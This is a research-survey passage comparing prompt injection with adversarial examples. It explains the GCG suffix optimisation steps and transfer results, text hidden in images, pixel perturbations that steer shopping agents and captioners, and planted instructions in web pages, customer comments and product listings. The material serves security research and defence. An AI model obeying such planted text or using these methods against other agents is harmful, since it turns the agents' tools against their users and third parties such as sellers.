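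The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't give the number of pages, so the increase may be only a few. Its explanation for the low numbers, like the one for gradient attacks on classifiers, is that criminals weigh effort against reward. Until recently, a hijacked agent often couldn't complete a harmful task reliably. Google expects more and better attacks now that agents are more capable and attackers can automate their own work.

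Both searches cover only public pages, and Google's leaves out most social media. Neither covers private mailboxes or company documents, where a targeted attacker would be more likely to plant an instruction. A search for known phrases will also miss an instruction worded to look like normal text.

Reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that criminals have become more interested in prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for injection. These reports are leads for further investigation, because security companies profit from concern about new threats, and a planted page is evidence of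 what its author wanted, not evidence that an agent paid. The pages Zscaler found would still be a change from the pranks and experiments in Google's search, because their apparent purpose is to take money from strangers.

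## Optimised text and images that steer language models and agents

An attacker can compute an input that steers a model instead of writing an instruction in plain language. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the pattern they added to the panda image in much the same way. The computed input may be a string of tokens that means nothing to a reader, or a photograph with changes too faint to see.

### Searching for text with a gradient

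An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but can only keep a token or replace it. The attacker can still calculate a gradient, because a language model first turns every token into a list of numbers. For each position in the text, the gradient shows how the loss would begin to change if the input moved slightly from the current token towards another. The attacker uses this to estimate the effect of a full replacement. FGSM uses the same kind of linear estimate, but replacing a token is a much larger step, so the estimate is often wrong.

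Early attacks of this kind did poorly. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model tuned to avoid toxic replies. The methods could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, and they made Vicuna output a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases.

The attacks may have failed on Vicuna because the model was robust or because the search was bad. To test this, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles known to have solutions. They took GPT-2, a small early model, and tried enormous numbers of short token sequences until some produced a very unlikely output. They then ran ARCA and GBDA to find any sequence that gave the same output. ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 31% and 10%. The failure of these attacks on a model was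 therefore very weak evidence that no harmful input existed. The researchers conjectured that a better search would find such inputs.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The better search came a month later. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack. The attacker takes a request that the model would refuse, adds a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens, and improves the suffix step by step:

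1. Choose a target opening for the reply, a phrase in which the model agrees to the request. The loss is −log *p*(opening | request + suffix), which falls as the opening becomes more probable.
2. Use the gradient to list, for each of the 20 positions, the 256 replacement tokens that look most likely to lower the loss.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from these lists and run the model on each one to get its true loss.
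4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, then return to step 2.

The attacker targets only the opening of the model's response because a model that has begun to comply usually continues, as Carlini and colleagues had also observed. Zou and colleagues made the opening repeat the request because a suffix that produced only "sure" might have led the model to a different topic.

The search ran for 500 steps, so a single 20-token suffix takes 256,000 runs of the model. This is still far fewer than trying every possible swap, which would take 640,000 runs for one step with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

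GCG differs only slightly from an older method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. Yet when the goal was to make Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

An attacker can also add up the losses for many requests and search for one suffix that works on all of them, the text counterpart of a universal perturbation. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 harmful requests, then tested them on 100 new ones. The suffixes worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

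The paper became famous because its suffixes also worked on models they were not optimised on. Zou and colleagues optimised the suffixes on small open models, mainly versions of Vicuna, then added them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to commercial chatbots. The table shows the share of requests each chatbot complied with.

| Target (2023 versions) | Request alone | With one suffix | With the best of several suffixes |
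|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of the suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, the researchers drew eight replies each time and needed only one to comply. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models did badly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make it an unusually good surrogate. They also noticed that the suffixes could overfit, as transfer improved during the first half of the search and then began to decline even as the loss on the surrogates kept falling.

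These results are for models now several generations old, and later researchers found transfer much less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure with 13 open models as targets. For three of the models that developers had trained on preferences between replies, the average increase in the share of harmful replies was zero. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version. Even suffixes optimised directly on the larger model raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average.

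Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They caution that OpenAI may have patched its models in the meantime. Some of the disagreement also comes from scoring. They used a classifier to detect harmful replies, while earlier work had often counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) still used phrase matching. It reports that a suffix from Vicuna worked on 87% of new requests to another open model, Mistral, and that adapting the suffix to Mistral by reinforcement learning added about 4 percentage points.

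For prompt injection, the attacker chooses a different target, such as the first tokens of a tool request, and puts the optimised string in a document instead of a user's message. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites one such attack by Shi and colleagues on a model that picks the best of several answers. The attacker adds an optimised string to one answer, and the model picks that answer regardless of its quality.

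### Why the search is weaker on text

PGD changes every pixel at each step, using one forward and one backward pass. GCG needs hundreds of forward passes to change one token, because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token and the attacker has to test candidate replacements. A good replacement may also become a bad one after a neighbouring token changes.

A short suffix also gives the attacker far fewer choices than an image does. Picking 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 amounts to about 300 yes-or-no choices. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, each of which can take up to 33 levels with ε = 16/255, for a total of about 760,000 yes-or-no choices. Many of these are redundant, but the attacker needs only a small fraction of them.

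Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend other methods. They point out that skilled people routinely beat algorithms at attacking language models, whereas algorithms that need little computation beat any human at attacking image classifiers, because nobody can work out the necessary pixel changes by hand.

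A failed GCG attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) gives an example with SecAlign, a training method meant to make models ignore instructions in data. A universal suffix that standard GCG found on one SecAlign model had a 0% success rate on a related one. Checkpoint-GCG, a stronger variant that works through copies of the model saved at successive stages of the defensive training, found universal suffixes that almost always succeeded on SecAlign models within five attempts.

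### Attackers that write sentences

Methods that search over whole texts have largely replaced GCG for testing defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used three such methods, none of which needs the target's gradients.

With reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model. It writes a batch of texts, and software tries each one on the target and scores the result. The software then adjusts the attacker model's parameters to make texts like the high-scoring ones more likely in the next batch. Over many rounds, the attacker model becomes specialised in attacking one target.

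Evolutionary search improves a population of texts without changing the attacker model's parameters. A language model rewrites the more promising candidates, and software tests the new versions and discards the weakest. This resembles the random search behind Square Attack, except that the random changes are sensible edits.

For the third method, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in 100%. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. Still, an attacker needs only one text that works, and can copy it from someone else.

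The texts that these searches produce resemble known prompt injections. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning attacks on models with defensive training mostly imitated system-level messages, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's role from its style. Another common trick was to present the attacker's task as a step that the agent must finish before it can do the user's, as the issue title in the Cline intrusion did. A filter that looks for gibberish would probably catch a GCG suffix but miss a polite paragraph about a new company policy.

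Some researchers use a surrogate's internals without following gradients. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, began with attacks that people had written for an online game. They ran 20,000 combinations on a 7-billion-parameter surrogate and trained a small classifier to predict from the surrogate's activations which attacks would succeed. To improve an attack, they replaced one randomly chosen token with a plausible alternative and rescored the result with the classifier. They always kept changes that the scoring rule favoured and sometimes kept others, which stops the search from settling too early.

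Li and colleagues never queried the target during the search. Their attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time across five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and 36.6% of the time on tasks that they had not used in training. The five models include the two open models that they used as surrogates, so the average overstates how well the attacks transfer to other models.

Successors to GCG have improved too, partly because AI agents now design them. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of more than 30 earlier algorithms and a program for testing new ones. It then wrote, tested and revised its own versions for 100 rounds. The practice task was to find 15 tokens that make a small model output 10 randomly chosen tokens.

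The best algorithm from this exercise also worked on a task the agent had never practised. The attack had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model with defensive training, print a fixed word by placing a string in untrusted data. The new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. Only the algorithm transferred, so an attacker still needs the target's parameters to optimise new strings.

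*Claudini* attributes most of the gain to new combinations and settings of known methods, and only a little to new ideas. The agent did far worse when it started with GCG alone. This suggests that the gap between text and image attacks was partly due to a lack of patient engineering, which now takes little effort. The attacks still require white-box access, which attackers rarely have to commercial models.

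### Images bring back small steps

A model that accepts pictures gives the attacker a continuous input again. In a typical design, an image encoder such as CLIP turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the format that the language model uses for tokens. The language model processes these picture "tokens" in the same sequence as the words, but they don't have to match any word in the vocabulary, and they vary smoothly with the pixels. An attacker who knows all the parameters can therefore compute the loss on a chosen reply and backpropagate it through the language model and the encoder to every pixel.

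Carlini and colleagues did this with PGD in the same 2023 paper in which the text attacks failed. They tried to make three open systems, LLaVA, Mini GPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter, begin their replies with a chosen toxic phrase. Every attempt succeeded within 500 steps. They set no limit on the size of the change and started from random noise rather than photographs, so the result doesn't show that the attack can be hidden. The final changes were still small, with an average L2 change of 0.86 for LLaVA and 2.5 to 3.9 for the others.

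Later work altered real photographs under a strict limit on how much each pixel could change. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with limits up to 8/255, LLaVA with its standard CLIP encoder produced the attacker's chosen caption in close to 100% of cases.

Whether the change has to be small depends on who is attacking. A user who wants a jailbreak can upload a picture of pure static, because nobody needs to be deceived. A third party attacking someone else's agent needs a picture that the victim, or a website's moderators, will accept as ordinary.

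### Writing inside a picture

The simplest image attack needs no gradients. Current models can read text in images, so an attacker can write an instruction on the picture, either in letters that anyone can see or in letters so close to the background colour that people overlook them. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) compared visible and hidden text in attacks on GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model released in late 2023, using only the model's outputs. The injected instruction was to reply with a fixed string instead of describing the photograph.

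Twelve wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time when they appeared in bright purple letters in the middle of the picture. The researchers then tried to hide the letters. They used an image-segmentation model to find large, even areas such as a road or a wall, placed the text there, and tested three ways of colouring it.

| Colour of the letters | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Bright purple | 100% |
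| One colour for all the text: the area's average, made slightly lighter | 64% |
| A separate colour for each letter, matched to the patch behind it | 25% |
| A separate colour for each pixel, blended with the original | 10% |

The better the letters blended in, the less often the model acted on them. Smaller letters were also less effective, and below a certain font size the attack almost never worked. With the most successful colouring, the basic text worked 41% of the time, and adding an instruction to ignore the particular objects in the photograph raised the rate to 64%.

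The letters in the 64% case were 20 brightness levels (out of 255) lighter than the average of their surroundings. This is close to the 16/255 per-pixel limit common in attacks on vision-language models, but replacing a textured surface with letters of a single colour can change some pixels by much more. Nagaraja and colleagues estimated visibility by pixel error, which doesn't measure whether people would notice the text.

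The test was also easier than a real attack on an agent. The model received only the picture, so there was no user request that might conflict with the injected text, and the target output was a harmless fixed string. The researchers tested only one model, but they plausibly expect the method to work on others that can read text in images, a skill developers want their models to have. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, visible writing succeeded less than 2% of the time on six open models, most of them small and dating from 2023. Models can't follow instructions in print too small for them to read, but newer models read much better.

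### A seller's photograph and a shopping agent

Pixel changes that contain no text become more dangerous when the model that sees the picture is part of an agent. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested this on copies of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can alter one picture in their own listing, within a perturbation limit of ε = 16/256. The picture makes up less than 5% of what the agent sees on the page. The researchers wrote 200 tasks, each with a specific attacker goal, such as making the agent misjudge a product's colour or price, put a particular item in the basket, or leave a comment.

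Some of these agents used a separate captioner, a small model that describes each picture in words for the main model. The main model may be GPT-4o, whose parameters are secret, but the captioner may be an open model that anyone can download. An attacker can use the captioner's gradients to alter an image so that it produces a chosen caption, which the agent's software then passes to the main model as text. The altered image only has to fool the weaker captioner, and the caption reaches GPT-4o as a written prompt injection.

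If the agent has no captioner, the attacker can use CLIP as a surrogate. Like the teddy-bear attack, Wu and colleagues' attack used several versions of CLIP, but it matched the picture to the attacker's chosen text rather than to a second picture. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) had earlier made harmless-looking pictures for jailbreaks with access only to the image encoder.

Wu and colleagues' attacks achieved the attacker's goal in up to 67% of tasks, depending on the agent and the attack. The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers kept only tasks that an agent could complete when it wasn't attacked, and they started each run on the page with the altered picture, so the agent couldn't miss it.

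The researchers also measured how an attack passes from one component to the next. If 80% of the captions carry the attacker's goal and the main model acts on half of those, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. Developers can use these measurements to see how much each component stops. Agents often include an evaluator, a second model that reviews the agent's work and can make it try again. An evaluator that the attacker couldn't reach lowered the success rate by 23% in relative terms. When the attacker also fooled components of this kind, success rose by 15% to 20% compared with an agent that had none, so a second model that looks at the same altered picture isn't an independent check.

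### Changing the question without changing the words

The CLIP attacks change how a model interprets an image. A user who asks about the colour of a car still gets an answer about colour, though perhaps the wrong one. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues described CrossMPI, an attack in which pixel changes also alter which question the model answers. The user's text stays the same, but the model responds as if it had been asked to name the animal in a picture of a sheep.

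The attacker computes the change on an open surrogate by minimising a sum of three terms:

*L* = *L*ₒᵤₜ + α*L*ₕ + β*L*_f

The first term is the usual loss on the reply that the attacker wants. The second term falls as the surrogate's internal activations for the altered picture and the user's question become more like its activations for the attacker's picture and the attacker's question. The last term penalises fine-grained noise, which people notice and which tends to fit only one model. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms. As in the EOT method for printed objects, the attacker averages the sum over several versions of the picture, including rotated, blurred and rescaled ones.

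Yang and colleagues compare activations in only a few middle layers of the network. They found these layers by changing the user's question and observing where the model's internal representation of the picture changed. In the middle layers of Mini GPT-4, rewording the question had little effect on the representation, but asking about a plant instead of an animal changed it a lot, so these layers seem to combine the picture with the question. In practice, the choice of layers made little difference. On one target, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with the middle layers, 89% with early ones and 87% with the last ones.

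The budget was 16/255 on average. The attacker could go above it near the main object but had to stay below it elsewhere, so the limit was slightly looser than usual.

When the attacker computed the change on a model other than the one attacked, the attack's success rate averaged 66.4% across six open models and three sets of pictures. An earlier method that also uses CLIP averaged 41% success and often left visible traces of the target picture, such as sheep-like shapes. The CLIP attack by Wu and colleagues averaged 12%.

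Success rates varied widely around this average. The attack succeeded 81% to 96% of the time on BLIP-2, but only 13% to 29% on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six targets. Four of the other targets are closely related to BLIP-2 and reuse parts of it. For each target, Yang and colleagues also reported the result from the surrogate that worked best, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one that was. The injected tasks were harmless questions about pictures, such as naming a sheep, which are very different from actions like sending an email.

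Ordinary JPEG compression also made the altered pictures less effective. In one set, the success rate fell from 100% to 13%, even against the model used to compute the changes. Many websites compress uploaded images, so a seller's altered photograph might no longer work after upload.

### Sound

Models that accept speech have the same weakness in principle. A recording is a long list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly, and an audio encoder passes it to the language model much as an image encoder passes a picture. Nagaraja and colleagues cite 2023 work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on hiding instructions in images and sounds. They also cite 2025 work by Geng and colleagues on optimised images and audio that carry malicious instructions, an attack that requires partial access to the model. Image attacks have received more study. An audio attack played through a loudspeaker would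 also have to work despite room noise and echo, just as a printed adversarial turtle has to work from different angles.

### How well the images transfer to closed models

Most commercial agents run on models whose parameters are secret, so the practical risk depends largely on whether attacks optimised on one model transfer to others. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test, reported in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised images to make a model comply with harmful requests, and tried them on more than 40 open models. An image always worked on the model it was optimised for, across a wide range of requests, but did almost nothing on other models.

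A single image optimised against eight models at once could jailbreak all eight, in about as many steps as one model takes, and still fail on every other model. It made no difference whether the target had the same image encoder or the same language model as a model used to optimise the image.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions in which transfer would work. They took models that had started from identical parameters and differed only in some additional training data. An image optimised on one model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack, which had little effect after three passes through the data instead of one. When the researchers attacked eight models very similar to a target together, transfer to the target was nearly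 complete. The exception was a target that had started from the same parameters but whose developers had first trained the connecting network separately.

These failures seem to conflict with M-Attack, which made GPT-4o describe an attacker's chosen content in up to 86% of test images. The most likely explanation is that the two attacks need different things in order to transfer. Encoders trained on pictures and captions represent teddy bears in largely similar ways, so a picture that resembles teddy bears to several versions of CLIP will often resemble them to a closed model too. A jailbreak image has to make the language model answer in a particular way, and that depends on how each model connects pictures to words. Jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, which supports this explanation, though Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't clearly understand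 the difference. They also stress that they don't claim transferable jailbreak images are impossible.

CrossMPI doesn't establish whether its attack works on closed models, because all six of its targets were open and it worked best between related models. So far, there is good evidence for two methods against closed models. One is to alter the image so that the model misidentifies what it shows, which is enough to mislead a shopping agent about a product. The other is to write the instruction in the image, where someone may see it.

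Many companies build products by training an open model further. They may keep their own parameters secret, but an attacker can download the original model and make several variants of it. This is close to the one condition in which Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer.

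## How far prompt injection and adversarial examples are the same problem

An altered photograph can mislead an agent about a product, and a planted sentence can make it forward an email. Researchers disagree about whether these attacks exploit the same weakness. If they do, the long failure to make image classifiers robust suggests that agents will stay vulnerable too. If they don't, someone might fix prompt injection without first solving adversarial examples.

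| | Adversarial example against a classifier | Prompt injection against an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The input or part of it, such as pixels, a sign's surface or a file's spare bytes | One item among many that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a review |
| Limits on the input | Usually a perturbation budget such as 8/255; a malicious file must still run | Usually none, apart from the length and format that the channel allows |
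| Whether search is needed | Usually, though a blurred logo sometimes works | Often not, though search helps against a defended agent |
| How success is defined | The label is wrong, or is the one the attacker chose | The agent carries out the attacker's task |
| Who is harmed | Whoever relies on the label | Usually the agent's user, sometimes a third party |
| What the output can do | Whatever the surrounding software does with a label | Anything the agent's tools and permissions allow |
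| Whether a person would notice | Often not, though stickers and masks are visible | Yes, if the person sees the text; attackers often hide it |

The rows on limits, search and visibility describe typical research more than any essential difference between the two problems. Researchers adopted the perturbation budget to compare attacks on images, and spammers never had one. Phishers blur logos without any search, while some injections come from long optimisation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 37 papers on all kinds of prompt injection. In 14 of them an algorithm searched for the text, and in 27 the attackers tried to keep the injection from being noticed.

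The victim of a prompt injection can be someone other than the agent's user. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to review a product based on recent customer comments. One comment, disguised as a safety warning, contains an instruction for any AI assistant to repeat its claim that the product is contaminated. If the attack works, the agent posts a damaging review that harms the seller.

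The row on success contains a deeper difference. A picture of a panda shows a panda no matter who sends it, so the source doesn't affect whether the classifier's answer is right. But whether an agent is right to forward the sales figures depends on whether the user or a stranger asked for it. To judge an agent's action, we have to know who requested it, and we can't tell that from the wording of the request.

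### The case for one problem

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade. Both kinds of attack do fit one formula:

find the *p* in *S* that minimises *L*(*f*(*c*, *p*), *t*)

Here *p* is the part of the input that the attacker chooses, *S* is the set of possible choices for *p*, *c* is the rest of the input, and *t* is the output the attacker wants. In a targeted attack on an image, *S* contains every picture within ε of the original, *c* is empty, and *t* is a label. In the planted email, *S* contains any text that fits in a message, *c* includes the system prompt and the user's request, and *t* is a tool request.

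This formula is only limited evidence that the two problems are the same, because SQL injection also fits it. An attacker picks a search term that makes the database do what the attacker wants, but people don't usually call that an adversarial example. SQL injection differs because a database engine follows rules that programmers wrote and can read, so they can work out which characters are dangerous. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so its defenders have to search for the inputs that make it fail, and they can't be sure they have found them all.

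Treating the two as the same problem is therefore most useful as advice about testing. A defence for a classifier or an agent may stop every known attack and still fail against one designed to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers forgot this when they moved to language models, and began testing defences on fixed lists of old prompts.

Prompt injection and adversarial examples differ in which attack methods work best. People, rather than automated methods, find the best attacks on language models, as they do in most of computer security. Image classifiers were the exception. Someone who assumed that the same methods work on both might run a weak gradient attack on a language model, see it fail and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

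### The case for two problems

Willison's blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) defines the attack by how developers build applications. "If there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection," he wrote in March 2024. He describes the target as "applications that are built on those models", rather than the models themselves. He was distinguishing injection from jailbreaking, but his definition also excludes adversarial examples such as the panda picture, which fooled GoogLeNet with no application around it and no trusted text to override.

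One of Willison's examples has no attacker. A demonstration chatbot answered questions by searching the documentation of a program that Willison had written. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, the search returned release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the chatbot answered as one. The application had put someone else's text into the prompt, and nobody had looked for a weakness in the model. An ordinary striped fence can also mislead a stereo camera without an attacker, so such accidents don't distinguish prompt injection from adversarial examples.

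David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also attributes prompt injection to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. He writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". But this premise also supports the view that prompt injection and adversarial examples are the same problem. If the model has no separate category for instructions, a planted sentence works only by changing the probabilities of the next tokens, and a string of gibberish or a pattern of pixels can change them too. His argument distinguishes prompt injection from older software flaws more clearly than from adversarial examples.

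*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by describing a task as an instruction, some data and a correct answer. An adversarial example alters the data so that the model still does the assigned task but gets it wrong, as when a spam filter passes a spam message. A prompt injection usually adds an instruction so that the model does a different task, such as printing a link instead of summarising a page.

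Liu and colleagues' injection detector relies on this difference. It gives a second model a simple task with a secret answer, adds the suspicious text, and checks whether the model still gives the answer. If it doesn't, the detector treats the text as an injection. Liu and colleagues concede that when the attacker's task is the same as the assigned one, an adversarial example can achieve what an injection would, and their detector is then less effective. The difference also helped defenders less than the first results suggested, since an adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues later succeeded 80% of the time, according to a chart that Willison reproduced.

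Another argument for treating them as two problems is that an injected agent may not have misread anything. GoogLeNet misclassified the panda, whereas an agent that follows a stranger's instruction to add oranges to a calendar has understood the instruction. Ye and colleagues dispute this because they think the model misjudges who is speaking. In one test on a conversation about gardening, they measured how strongly a model represented its own written reasoning as reasoning. The average score was 85% with the correct role tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words.

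If that is right, injection involves a perceptual error about the source of a text rather than its content. It can also resemble an altered photograph. The researchers, whom Willison quotes, describe the rewording that made their forged reasoning mostly fail as "a change nearly invisible to humans". The comparison is loose, because a reader can see that the words have changed but thinks the change unimportant.

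Not every injection happens because the model misjudges who is speaking. In the Cline intrusion, the application put a stranger's issue title inside the maintainers' own message, so even a model that followed role tags perfectly would have attributed the title to the maintainers. The mistake was in the application, as Willison's definition implies, and better perception by the model would not have corrected it.

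Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, offers a third explanation. He uses "prompt injection" for what most security researchers call jailbreaks, and argues that the most effective ones exploit conflicts between the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers train into a model. In one example, a student asks the model to help them practise for a debate by arguing for an offensive position. Even if the student's story is true, being helpful conflicts with avoiding harmful content. The model can understand the request completely and still prioritise the wrong norm.

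Millière also considers the objection that models fail to notice absurd stories. He replies that a model can usually identify such a story as odd when asked directly, so the failure must come later, when the model weighs its norms. This is plausible for many jailbreaks, but it explains less about the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested, where absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones. It also doesn't fit the planted calendar entry, because a reminder to buy oranges is harmless and the only problem is that the user didn't ask for it.

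### Why language models make the problem harder

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a view between the two camps. They treat attacks on classifiers and on language models as one field, but argue that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of research may produce little progress. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

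Success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier. An image attack succeeds if a small change produces a wrong label, but scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether the reply is harmful. Many researchers now use another language model to judge, although that model makes mistakes and an attacker may be able to fool it too. Some harmful replies also reveal no new weakness, as when a user asks a model to repeat harmful text and it does.

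A perturbation budget limits how far an attacker can change an original input. Image researchers need this limit because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, because the developer wants the model never to give the harmful reply, whatever the input. Jailbreaks also lack an exact loss, so attackers have to optimise a substitute goal, as they do with GCG. Without a budget or an exact loss, it is hard to compare attacks or to prove that a defence works.

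Prompt injection is easier to score. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear and that a test environment can check whether the agent carried it out, for example by sending an email, although their summary lists defining success among the challenges. The other difficulties remain. Realistic environments take a lot of work to build, and an attack can unfold over many tool calls whose results the attacker never sees. Companies also change their models without notice, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an earlier experiment.

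Rando and colleagues respond to four alternative views, including the view that the field has finally turned from toy problems to real ones, which were always going to be messy. They accept that demonstrating a clear and immediate danger can be valuable even if nobody can define it precisely. But they think scientific understanding requires narrow problems with measurable answers, and they want researchers to make clear in each paper whether they aim to demonstrate a danger or to advance scientific understanding.

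Rando and colleagues question the view that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples. On that view, a chatbot must simply never explain how to build a bomb, while a classifier must label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way. They argue that a user can split a forbidden question into innocent parts, which makes it hard to define or test whether the chatbot has obeyed the rule. Prompt injection lacks even this supposed advantage, because an agent has to send emails for its user but refuse to send the same emails for a stranger.

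Some developers think that layers of safeguards can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such safeguards have protected users, but object that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret. Others point out that each generation of models is harder to attack. Critics reply that this is true of the average attack, while security depends on the worst one.

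Part of the difficulty may be temporary. In *Claudini*, an AI agent improved the algorithms that search for adversarial text, so the advantage of human attackers over automated search may shrink. But better search won't settle which replies count as harmful, and it helps attackers at least as much as defenders.

### A product description without instructions

A seller can change what a shopping agent buys without telling it to do anything. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence can be worth. They showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one description, and asked which product it would recommend to a customer. They then raised the price of that product in steps, up to 26% above its rival's. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the smallest premium *g* at which

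*S*(*g*) ≤ ½

where *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model still chooses the more expensive product. The researchers alternated which product got the sentence and which came first, because models tend to favour the first option.

Measuring strength in price reveals differences that a simple count of choices would miss. Six of the tested sentences or framings each won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, the weakest would offset a price increase of $1.60 and the strongest an increase of $21.40.

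Buecheler and colleagues caution that this influence doesn't by itself show an irrational bias, because if 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is some evidence of quality. A clearer case is a pair of listings that give the same information in different words. One says that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, and the other says that one out of ten returns it. The favourable wording was worth one of the largest premiums in the study. A model that recommends the more expensive product because of this wording seems to have served the customer badly, unless it took the higher price as a sign of quality, which the researchers couldn't rule out.

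*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) compared false advertising with injection in two simulated markets. In some runs, businesses added invented awards and reviews or scare stories about competitors to their descriptions. In others, they added fake system instructions telling agents whom to choose. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted both, although a strongly worded injection affected Gemini in one market. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that used an injection. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews.

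The product description without instructions meets Willison's condition for prompt injection, because the application combines the seller's text with a trusted prompt. It doesn't fit most accounts of prompt injection, though, because it contains no command and the agent keeps doing its assigned task. By Liu and colleagues' test, it is an adversarial example. Perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't stop it, because an agent has to use descriptions as data to choose a product.

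The term "adversarial example" fits only if the model's resulting choice is wrong, and shopping has no equivalent of the correct label. If a seller claims a false award that deceives the agent and would also deceive a careful person, the seller has committed ordinary fraud and the model has shown no special weakness. Product descriptions therefore range from true sentences in flattering words to the attack in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), in which a merchant hides an instruction to rank its product first. Work by Kumar and Lakkaraju, cited in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), falls between the two. It examines a specially constructed text sequence that makes a model more likely to recommend a product.

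### An image without writing

Suppose a photograph contains no text, but its pixels make an agent output a tool request that the user never wanted. An attacker with the model's parameters could search for such an image with the method Carlini and colleagues used to make LLaVA produce toxic phrases. The attacker would instead target a tool request and limit how much each pixel can change.

This attack matches adversarial examples in the table's rows about the input. It needs a search, a person would probably miss the change to the picture, and the picture may fail on any model other than the one it was computed for. It matches prompt injection in the rows about the output, because a third party has used the agent's permissions to replace the user's task. It also meets Willison's condition, since the software puts the picture's tokens in the same sequence as the trusted prompt.

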